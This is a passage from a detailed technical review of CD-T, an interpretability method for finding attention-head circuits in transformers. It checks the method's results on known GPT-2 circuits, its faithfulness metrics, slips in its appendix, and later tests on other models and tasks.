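| Set β to zero | (0, 1) | (1, 4) | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Another source that scores 0.4 would rank below this one in the first two cases and above it in the third. The paper leaves that choice open, so two programs that follow it could keep different heads.

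## Which known circuits did the transformer version recover?

Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on three tasks for which other researchers had already found a circuit by hand. CD-T averaged 97% on a measure of how well its ranking of heads matched the manual circuits, and its circuits reproduced most of each model's score. The match is looser when the heads are compared individually, and the paper's appendix contains several slips that affect how far readers can trust the figures.

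### The three tasks and their manual circuits

The first task is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model prefers the right name to the other in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They traced this ability to 26 of the model's attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before. Induction heads also detect the repetition, using information that previous token heads have copied from the first "John" to the word after it. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John") use these signals to steer the name mover heads towards "Mary", which the name mover heads then copy to the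 output.

Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers, which reduce the probability of the correct name, may help the model make less confident predictions. When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers compensated.

The second task is greater-than. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. Its score, the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, averaged 0.817 on a scale from −1 to 1. In their circuit, seven heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the last word, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. When they fed the rest of the model a start year ending in 01, the score was still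 0.727. The MLPs do the comparing, so a search among heads can find only the part of this circuit that carries the year.

The docstring task uses a small model with four layers, 32 heads and no MLPs, trained partly on Python code. A docstring is a description inside a Python function, often with one line for each argument. If the function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and the docstring has already described load and size, the next name should be files. The score is the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the other argument names. The model answers correctly only 60 to 65% of the time, so Hsu and colleagues kept only the prompts it gets right. The manual circuit has eight heads, and the researchers who found it noticed that adding three more improved its performance. Hsu and colleagues call the larger set the augmented circuit.

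### What the 97% measures

To compare a ranking of heads with a manual circuit, Hsu and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), a standard measure for tests that sort items into two groups. Suppose a model has six heads, the manual circuit consists of A and B, and a method ranks the heads A, C, B, D, E, F. The analyst moves a cutoff down this list and records two shares at each step.

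| Heads kept | Share of manual heads kept | Share of other heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, C | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/4 |
| All six | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the first share against the second gives the ROC curve, and the area under it here is 0.875. The area equals the share of pairs of one manual head and one other head that the ranking puts in the right order. The ranking gets one of the eight pairs wrong because it puts C before B. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

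When the manual circuit is small, the area can be high even if many of the top heads are wrong. The manual circuit for greater-than has 8 heads, which leaves 136 others. A method that ranked four wrong heads first and the eight manual heads next would misorder only 32 of the 1,088 pairs of a manual head and another head. Its area would be 0.97, but half of its top eight heads would be wrong.

The curves may also be coarse. The docstring model has only 32 heads, so with cutoffs between 1% and 10%, CD-T's search keeps between one head and about three or four per round. The shape of a curve with so few distinct points depends a good deal on how the program joins them.

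### Against ACDC and EAP

To make the results comparable, Hsu and colleagues ran both baselines on whole heads instead of connections. Conmy and colleagues consider scoring heads less appropriate for ACDC, though more appropriate for some other methods. Hsu and colleagues also chose the version of ACDC that compares the full output probabilities of the circuit and the model, because it had done better in earlier tests. That version did do better on IOI, but Conmy and colleagues got good results on docstring with the task's own score.

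ACDC took much longer to run than the other methods but did not achieve a larger area than they did on any task. The paper concludes that CD-T cut the running time from hours to seconds compared with both baselines, but only ACDC took hours. The main evidence for CD-T over EAP in this test is therefore its slightly larger area on two tasks, IOI and greater-than.

Hsu and colleagues left out EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the normal and the corrupted activations. They explain that it had performed about as well as EAP on these tasks and should take longer by a constant factor. The omission matters more now because a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for methods of this kind, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

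They also did not test a combination that Syed and colleagues had recommended, which uses EAP to discard most connections with little compute and then runs ACDC on the rest. On the docstring task, this combination recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone, and it leaves ACDC far fewer connections to test.

### Indirect object identification, round by round

Besides the automatic search, Hsu and colleagues used CD-T to trace the IOI circuit manually, with Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis guiding their choice of targets and positions. The results therefore show how well CD-T's scores agree with the earlier findings when the analyst already knows where to look, but not that the automatic algorithm would have taken the same route. Below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

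The first round measured relevance to the output. It found all three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backup name movers.

The second round targeted the name movers at the last word. It found the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10, even though the published rules give no credit to a source that acts only on a later head's queries. It missed 8.6, the fourth S-inhibition head.

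The third round targeted the S-inhibition heads and searched at the second "John". CD-T found the induction heads 5.5, 5.8 and 5.9 and the duplicate token head 3.0. It missed the induction head 6.9 and instead found 5.10, which is not in the manual circuit. Hsu and colleagues call this their first minor disagreement with the earlier analysis, although the previous round had already missed 8.6.

The last two rounds traced the induction heads. At the second "John", head 3.0 scored so high that it mostly obscured the other duplicate token heads. At the word after the first "John", CD-T found the previous token head 4.11. The other previous token head, 2.2, ranked near the top, as did some heads that the manual analysis does not include.

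| Type of head | Found in the walk-through | In the manual circuit but not found |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Backup name mover | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Duplicate token | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Previous token | 4.11 | 2.2 (a top contender) |

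The walk-through found 16 of the 26 heads in the manually identified circuit, including at least one of every type. Five of the ten missing heads are backups, and their absence is understandable because CD-T can find only backups that already contribute in a normal run. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers and picking the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect. Hsu and colleagues nonetheless consider CD-T especially good at finding backup and negative heads, and cite this to explain its larger ROC AUC. They do not report how many of these heads EAP or ACDC found, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

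The missing S-inhibition head, 8.6, is harder to excuse, because it was one of only four heads that significantly reduced the logit difference when Wang and colleagues path-patched each head's contribution to the name movers' queries. It is unclear whether 5.10 is a mistake. Ablating it at the second "John" and measuring the effect on the S-inhibition heads would help settle this.

### The heads found for docstring

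For the docstring task, the appendix prints the circuit that CD-T found. It includes five of the eight heads in the manual circuit (0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 3.0 and 3.6) and misses the other three (0.2, 0.4 and 2.0). It also includes all three heads that the augmented circuit adds to the manual one (0.1, 1.0 and 2.3), and one head that is in neither circuit (0.0).

The three heads that CD-T missed, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.0, all work through other heads' keys. In the manual analysis, 0.2 and 0.4 write information that head 1.4 uses to decide where to attend, and 2.0 does the same for 3.0 and 3.6, the heads that copy the answer. CD-T would be expected to miss them because its rules give little or no credit for redirecting attention. It did find the previous token head 4.11 on IOI, which also works through keys, but there the analysts had chosen the target and position by hand.

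This circuit is also hard to reconcile with a very high ROC AUC. Hsu and colleagues scored the docstring task against only the eight original heads, so head 0.0 and the three heads that improve the circuit count as errors. A ranking that puts these four heads above the three original heads that the circuit missed gets at least 12 of the 192 pairs wrong, so its AUC can't exceed 0.94. The other two tasks would then need to average at least 98.6% for the average over all three to be 97%. Alternatively, the published circuit may have come from different settings than those in the comparison, or pruning may have changed it.

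### How much of the score the circuits reproduce

Hsu and colleagues also tested the circuits without reference to the manual ones. They define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average task score, C is the circuit with all other heads ablated, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every head ablated. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than having no heads at all, and 1 means it scores the same as the full model. The next table gives the published scores for docstring, with the faithfulness that follows from them.

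| Docstring | Score | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.661 | 100% | 1 |
| Augmented manual circuit (11 heads) | 3.524 | 66% | 0.98 |
| CD-T circuit | 3.235 | 57% | 0.93 |
| Manual circuit (8 heads) | 2.884 | 54% | 0.87 |
| All heads ablated | −2.095 | 0% | 0 |

CD-T's circuit scores between the two manual ones, which fits its size. It reproduces 93% of the model's score but gives the right answer on only 57% of the prompts, while the full model gets every prompt right. This may be because the average includes many prompts with a negative score, or because the circuit often ranks a word that is not an argument name highest, which the score ignores. The problem is not specific to CD-T, since the manual circuits have it too. A faithfulness near 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit behaves like the model on individual prompts.

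On the greater-than task, CD-T's circuit scored 0.761 and the manually identified heads scored 0.768, compared with 0.817 for the full model. The two circuits gave the right answer on 98.1% and 98.9% of the prompts, respectively, and both included all of the model's MLPs. Hanna and colleagues also ablated most of the MLPs in their own test, which gave the 0.727 reported above, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable, as Hsu and colleagues point out.

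The most faithful CD-T circuits contained 0.4% of the nodes for IOI, 5.5% for greater-than and 31.3% for docstring. These percentages make the circuits look more different in size than they are, because IOI uses a different kind of node. For greater-than and docstring, a node is a whole head, so the circuits contain 8 of 144 heads and 10 of 32 heads. For IOI, a node is a head at one token position. A 14-token prompt has 2,016 such nodes, so 0.4% is about eight. Counted the same way, the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 1.1% of the nodes.

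### Adding heads one at a time

Another experiment added nodes one by one in order of importance, with everything else ablated, and tracked faithfulness. On all three tasks, CD-T's ranking reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer nodes than EAP's. ACDC was too slow to include. The manual circuits scored higher than both methods' circuits of the same size, which suggests, according to the paper, that automated methods can still improve.

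Reaching a faithfulness of 1 early is somewhat ambiguous evidence when some heads work against the task. Suppose the helpful heads add 5 to the logit difference and the negative heads subtract 1.5, so the full model scores 3.5. A method that ranks all the helpful heads first will reach 3.5 after adding only 70% of their effect. The circuit's faithfulness is then exactly 1, though it contains no negative heads and lacks some of the helpful ones. Adding the remaining helpful heads will make it overshoot. A fairer test would count the nodes each method needs before its faithfulness stays close to 1, or compare the circuit's answers with the model's on every prompt.

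The tests are also lenient about connections. Each head that CD-T keeps retains all its links to the rest of the circuit, whether or not the model needs them for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing circuits that ACDC found. One kept only the connections ACDC selected, and the other kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The more lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The CD-T results don't include claims about connections, so this leniency doesn't make them wrong, and EAP was tested the same way. But the results show only that these heads are enough to do most of the task when all the connections among them are kept and every MLP is in place.

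### Better than chance

A small circuit could score well by luck, so Hsu and colleagues drew random sets of heads of increasing size and compared their faithfulness with that of the CD-T circuit. The CD-T circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's nodes on IOI and greater-than, and up to about 80% of the nodes on docstring.

The paper describes these results by saying that CD-T circuits are "80% more faithful than random circuits", but the test measures how often a CD-T circuit is more faithful than a random one, not by how much. If a random circuit had a faithfulness of 0.5, a circuit that was 80% more faithful would have 0.9.

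Beating large random circuits is also easier than it sounds. On greater-than, a random circuit with 60% of the heads (86 of them) has less than a 2% chance of including all eight heads on the reference list. Most random circuits, even large ones, will lack something important. The comparison also favours CD-T because Hsu and colleagues picked the most faithful CD-T circuit from several settings but did not do the same for the random circuits. They also repeated the sampling only ten times. If that means ten random circuits of each size, winning eight out of ten is consistent with a true win rate of about 44% to 97%. The test does show that not just any small set of heads would have done as well.

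### Slips in the appendix

The table for greater-than gives a score of −2.095 for the model with all heads ablated, but that score is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot be lower than −1. The docstring table has the same number in the same place, where it is plausible because the docstring score is a difference between logits. Someone probably copied the number from one table to the other.

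The mistake matters because faithfulness is set to zero at the ablated score. With an ablated score of −2.095, the faithfulness of CD-T's greater-than circuit is 0.98. If the ablated score were 0, it would be 0.93, and at the lowest possible score, −1, it would be 0.97. The manual circuit's faithfulness would change by almost the same amount, so the comparison between the two would still hold. The paper's plots are affected only if the program that made them also used the wrong value.

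The reference list for IOI mistakenly includes head 11.0 instead of 11.10, which is one of the two negative name movers. Hsu and colleagues report finding 11.10 in their first round, so they knew of it. If the program used the list as printed, every method that correctly ranked 11.10 near the top and 11.0 near the bottom lost up to 143 of the 3,068 pairs, or nearly five points of ROC AUC. This would have lowered CD-T's score more than that of a method that has trouble finding negative heads.

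The list for greater-than contains the seven heads that Hanna and colleagues name in their text, plus head 6.1. It omits heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which they add in a fuller version of their circuit that reaches back to the input words. A method would lose points for finding these three.

The docstring circuit printed for CD-T lists head 1.4 twice, so it has nine different heads, but the reported size of 31.3% corresponds to ten. Either the authors counted head 1.4 twice or the second 1.4 is a misprint for another head. If it is a misprint, the tenth head could be one of the three that CD-T appears to have missed, which would raise the overlap with the manual circuit to six of eight.

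### What agreement with a manual circuit can prove

Syed and colleagues point out that this type of test works only for tasks people already understand, which are the ones that least need an automated method. They also note that the manual circuits are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison.

The IOI circuit is a good example because Wang and colleagues tested it unusually thoroughly. It reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads left a gap of only 0.1, so it does better on this measure despite being less complete. They therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two logit differences stayed close. They did for random sets of heads and for whole types of head. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that most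 disrupted the match, they found some that left the two 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the manual circuit does not capture. A method that found one of these would score lower when compared with the manual circuit, and a method that reproduced that circuit exactly would miss them too.

A task may also have more than one valid circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a sequence-copying task with words of different frequency and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed in structure, even between runs on words of the same frequency. But they worked about equally well on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. If IOI is similar, CD-T's choice of head 5.10 over 6.9 could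 be a legitimate alternative. By the same reasoning, recovering most of a manual circuit does not establish that the circuit is the only mechanism, or even the main one.

The agreement is some evidence for CD-T because the methods differ. Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues found their circuits by intervening in the model and measuring how much its performance dropped. CD-T computes its scores from the model's normal activations, using rules that involve several arbitrary choices. If those choices had made the scores meaningless, CD-T would be unlikely to have ranked the name movers, both negative name movers and most of the S-inhibition heads near the top. The agreement is not fully independent, since Hsu and colleagues took their mean activations for IOI from the same type of random-name prompts that Wang and colleagues had used. It still suggests that CD-T's rankings broadly follow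 the causal importance of heads on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about the size of any individual score, because a ROC curve depends only on the ranking.

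## Does the transformer version work outside its three test tasks?

Some evidence suggests that CD-T, the transformer version, works on other tasks, but nearly all of it comes from modified versions of the method. Hsu and colleagues tried an early version on medical documents, another team adapted CD-T to sentiment in Indonesian languages, and a reimplementation in a software toolkit had mixed results. The largest model in these tests has about 3 billion parameters. No independent team appears to have repeated the original comparison with ACDC and EAP.

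### The limits its creators state

Hsu and colleagues write that their results cover only a few models, datasets and rival methods. The larger of their two models, GPT-2 small, has 124 million parameters. They suggest that later work add MLPs to the circuits, and they list the hand-tuned settings and the unsigned score between heads as limits of the method. The method finds heads, but the analyst has to use other methods to work out what they do.

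The CD-T paper describes the method as compatible with all transformer types, but its final version gives no results for a model like BERT and no rules for some parts of newer models. In Llama models, for example, each MLP multiplies content by a gate, so the analyst has to decide how to assign the interaction terms, as in an LSTM.

### What a user needs from the method

To fine-tune a few important heads, a researcher needs only a method that ranks the most important ones correctly. Shrinking a model by deleting its lowest-ranked components is safe only if those components are all unimportant, because deleting a single essential one can ruin the model. A circuit has to do the task when everything outside it is ablated. A causal claim, such as that the model relies on a certain head to avoid repeating a name, requires evidence that changing the head changes the behaviour as predicted.

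Suppose heads A and B both write the correct answer and either one is enough. CD-T correctly ranks them first and second, and a circuit with A but not B reproduces the model's score. Yet removing A from the full model changes nothing, because B is still there. The ranking and the circuit both pass their tests even though the model does not depend on A.

### Pathology reports

The first version of the CD-T paper, from July 2024, used 2,907 pathology reports on prostate cancer. A BERT model classified each report by its primary Gleason score, a grade for the most common tissue pattern in the tumour. This task is harder than the three later ones because the reports are long and do not follow a template.

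CD-T's circuit had a faithfulness of 46.0%, compared with 41.9% for path patching and about 1% for random circuits. CD-T clearly found heads that matter for the task, but its lead over path patching was small, and 46% is far below the 93% or more that the final version reached on greater-than and docstring.

The final paper changed the splitting rules and the relevance score but left out the pathology task, so it does not show whether the new rules would do better on these reports. The claim that CD-T works on BERT-type models is therefore based on results from the older rules.

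### Sentiment in Indonesian languages

Nur'aini and colleagues wanted to adapt a language model to languages with little training data by changing only the heads that matter for the task. Their main dataset, NusaX, contains the same sentiment-labeled texts in Indonesian and several local languages. They used Indonesian examples to search for the heads, then fine-tuned those heads on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau.

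Each head's baseline was its class-balanced mean over ordinary Indonesian examples. This removes the need to write comparison prompts but makes β less specific. On the name task, β mostly reflects the names, whereas here it reflects everything that sets a review apart from the average one, including its topic.

The signed score filters out some of this. At the output, it is the relevant part of the correct label's logit minus the average relevant part for the other labels. For a positive review, a head whose relevant parts are 1.2 for "positive", 0.3 for "neutral" and −0.6 for "negative" scores 1.2 − (−0.15) = 1.35. A head that raised all three logits equally would score zero.

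The resulting circuits contained an average of 63 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 53 of the 672 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Nur'aini and colleagues tested them against three control sets of the same size: random heads from outside the circuit, heads with scores near zero, and heads with the most negative scores. The table shows what percentage of its accuracy the model lost when they replaced each set's outputs with their means.

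| Model and language | CD-T heads | Random other heads | Scores near zero | Most negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, Indonesian | 52.8 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1B, average of four target languages | 33.4 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 3B, Indonesian | 53.9 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| 3B, average of four target languages | 23.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

Removing the CD-T heads hurt performance the most in every row. The result for the four target languages is especially useful because the search used only Indonesian text. The CD-T heads also did the task better on their own. With all other heads ablated, the 1B model kept 81% of its Indonesian accuracy with the CD-T heads, compared with 39% to 43% with the control heads.

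Removing the heads with strongly negative scores made the 3B model lose 31% of its accuracy on Indonesian (last column). This casts doubt on the sign of the scores, because such heads should push the model away from the correct label, and removing them should help or at least do little harm. They may do other necessary work besides pushing toward or away from a label. The ranking is good at the top, but in this model it would be a poor guide to which heads are safe to delete.

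The controls are either taken from the same CD-T ranking or chosen at random. None uses a ranking from another method, such as EAP, so the test shows that CD-T chooses heads better than chance, but not that it is the best way to choose them.

### Do the chosen heads make fine-tuning work better?

The choice of heads mattered much less for the adaptation itself. The next table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on a target language, averaged over languages, training sizes and four random seeds. The emotion and topic tests measure whether the model kept abilities that the training did not target.

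| Model and test | Before | CD-T heads | Random other heads | Most negative scores | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, target language | 49.8 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| 1B, Indonesian sentiment | 73.5 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| 1B, emotion | 41.3 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 32.9 | 6.1 |
| 1B, topic | 51.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 69.2 | 12.2 |
| 3B, target language | 30.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
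| 3B, topic | 20.0 | 68.5 | 70.3 | 58.1 | 5.0 |

Fine-tuning only the CD-T heads preserved the two untargeted abilities far better than fine-tuning the whole model, which nearly destroyed them. But random heads from outside the circuit gave almost the same accuracy in the target languages, and in the 3B model they did slightly better on topics. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can make heads useful for a task they had no part in before. They recommend the CD-T heads for their good balance of results and the clear reason for choosing them, rather than for the highest accuracy.

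They also tested Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were near chance, so the researchers first trained them on 250 English examples. Removing the CD-T heads again hurt performance most, but keeping only those heads preserved less of the ability than it did on sentiment. On Qwen, tuning the control heads gave slightly better accuracy in the target languages (64.5% against 63.5%). The CD-T heads are important for this task but aren't a full circuit for it.

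This variant needs a task with a short list of possible answers and a model that can already do it. Its circuits also leave out MLPs, and Nur'aini and colleagues describe the circuits as useful targets for training, not complete explanations of the model's behaviour.

### An outside implementation disagrees about the heads

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library of thirteen circuit-finding methods that includes their own implementation of CD-T. They ran six of the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and counted how many of 15 known heads appeared among each method's top 15 components. The table shows four of the six methods. For the patching score, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, and for the ablation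 score, they replaced it with zeros. A score of 1 on either means the circuit matches the full model.

| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Share of known heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% | 87 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% | 25 |

CD-T was the fastest and had the best ablation score, but it found none of the known heads. The good scores are weaker evidence than they look because the circuits in this test keep about 70% of the model's components, roughly 110 of 156. EAP-IG's circuit did 2.1 times as well as a random one of the same size, so size alone doesn't guarantee a high score, but Seth and colleagues do not report that comparison for CD-T.

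Twelve of CD-T's top 15 components were MLPs, which is every MLP in GPT-2 small. Hsu and colleagues left MLPs out of the ranking, so the two tests measure different things. But that does not explain why the other three components were heads outside the known set. These heads ranked above all the name movers, which Hsu and colleagues had found in their first round.

The cause could be the starting split. Hsu and colleagues took their means from prompts with random names, while Seth and colleagues describe CD-T as needing only clean prompts. It could also be a step the published paper doesn't fully specify, such as the rule for layer normalisation or the division of scores by the layer average. The library's documented approximations can't be the cause, because they concern rotary position encoding and gated MLPs, which GPT-2 doesn't have. Running the original code with MLPs in the ranking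 would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Using the scores to prune a model

Seth and colleagues also used each method's scores to choose 30% of the heads and MLPs in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to delete, then tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. With CD-T's scores, the model kept 50.2% of its original accuracy, slightly less than after random deletion (51.9%). It kept 86.6% with EAP's scores and all of it with those from Taylor, a standard pruning method.

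The original accuracy was 75.5%, so the model pruned with CD-T's scores got about 38% of the questions right, worse than a coin toss. Two unrelated pruning methods produced almost the same accuracy, which suggests that all three pruned models gave the same answer to almost every question.

Nur'aini and colleagues got good results from CD-T on the same Llama model, but they used the highest-ranked heads and left every MLP in place. Pruning depends on which components rank lowest, and its ranking includes MLPs. The implementations also differ, and the pruning result comes from one task and one random seed. That result is a good reason to check the outcome of any pruning based on CD-T scores, but it is weak evidence about whether the highest-scoring heads are important.

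Across ten ways of choosing components, those with higher patching scores tended to give lower accuracy after pruning (a rank correlation of −0.78). Seth and colleagues conclude that faithfulness describes what a circuit explains but does not predict what happens when someone acts on it. Their fine-tuning experiments agree with those of Nur'aini and colleagues. Over 16 combinations of selection method and model, training the selected parameters gave the same accuracy on average as training a random set of equal size.

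### Comparisons that leave CD-T out

Some recent papers could have tested CD-T but didn't. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites CD-T as a method that avoids pairs of normal and corrupted prompts, which its own method also aims to do. It compares the new method with a random ranking, two rankings based on raw gradients and three versions of EAP, on twelve tasks in two small models. On indirect object identification, the new method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head manual circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, but not CD-T.

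*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does not test CD-T either, but its experiment is a good model for the missing test. RelP estimates the effect of activation patching by passing relevance backwards through the network. The researchers correlated these estimates with the real patching effects on 100 prompts, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the usual gradient estimate. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, the only components in the published CD-T circuits.

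The same check would show how closely CD-T's scores match causal effects. On GPT-2 small, it would take about as much computation as the first round of CD-T's search.
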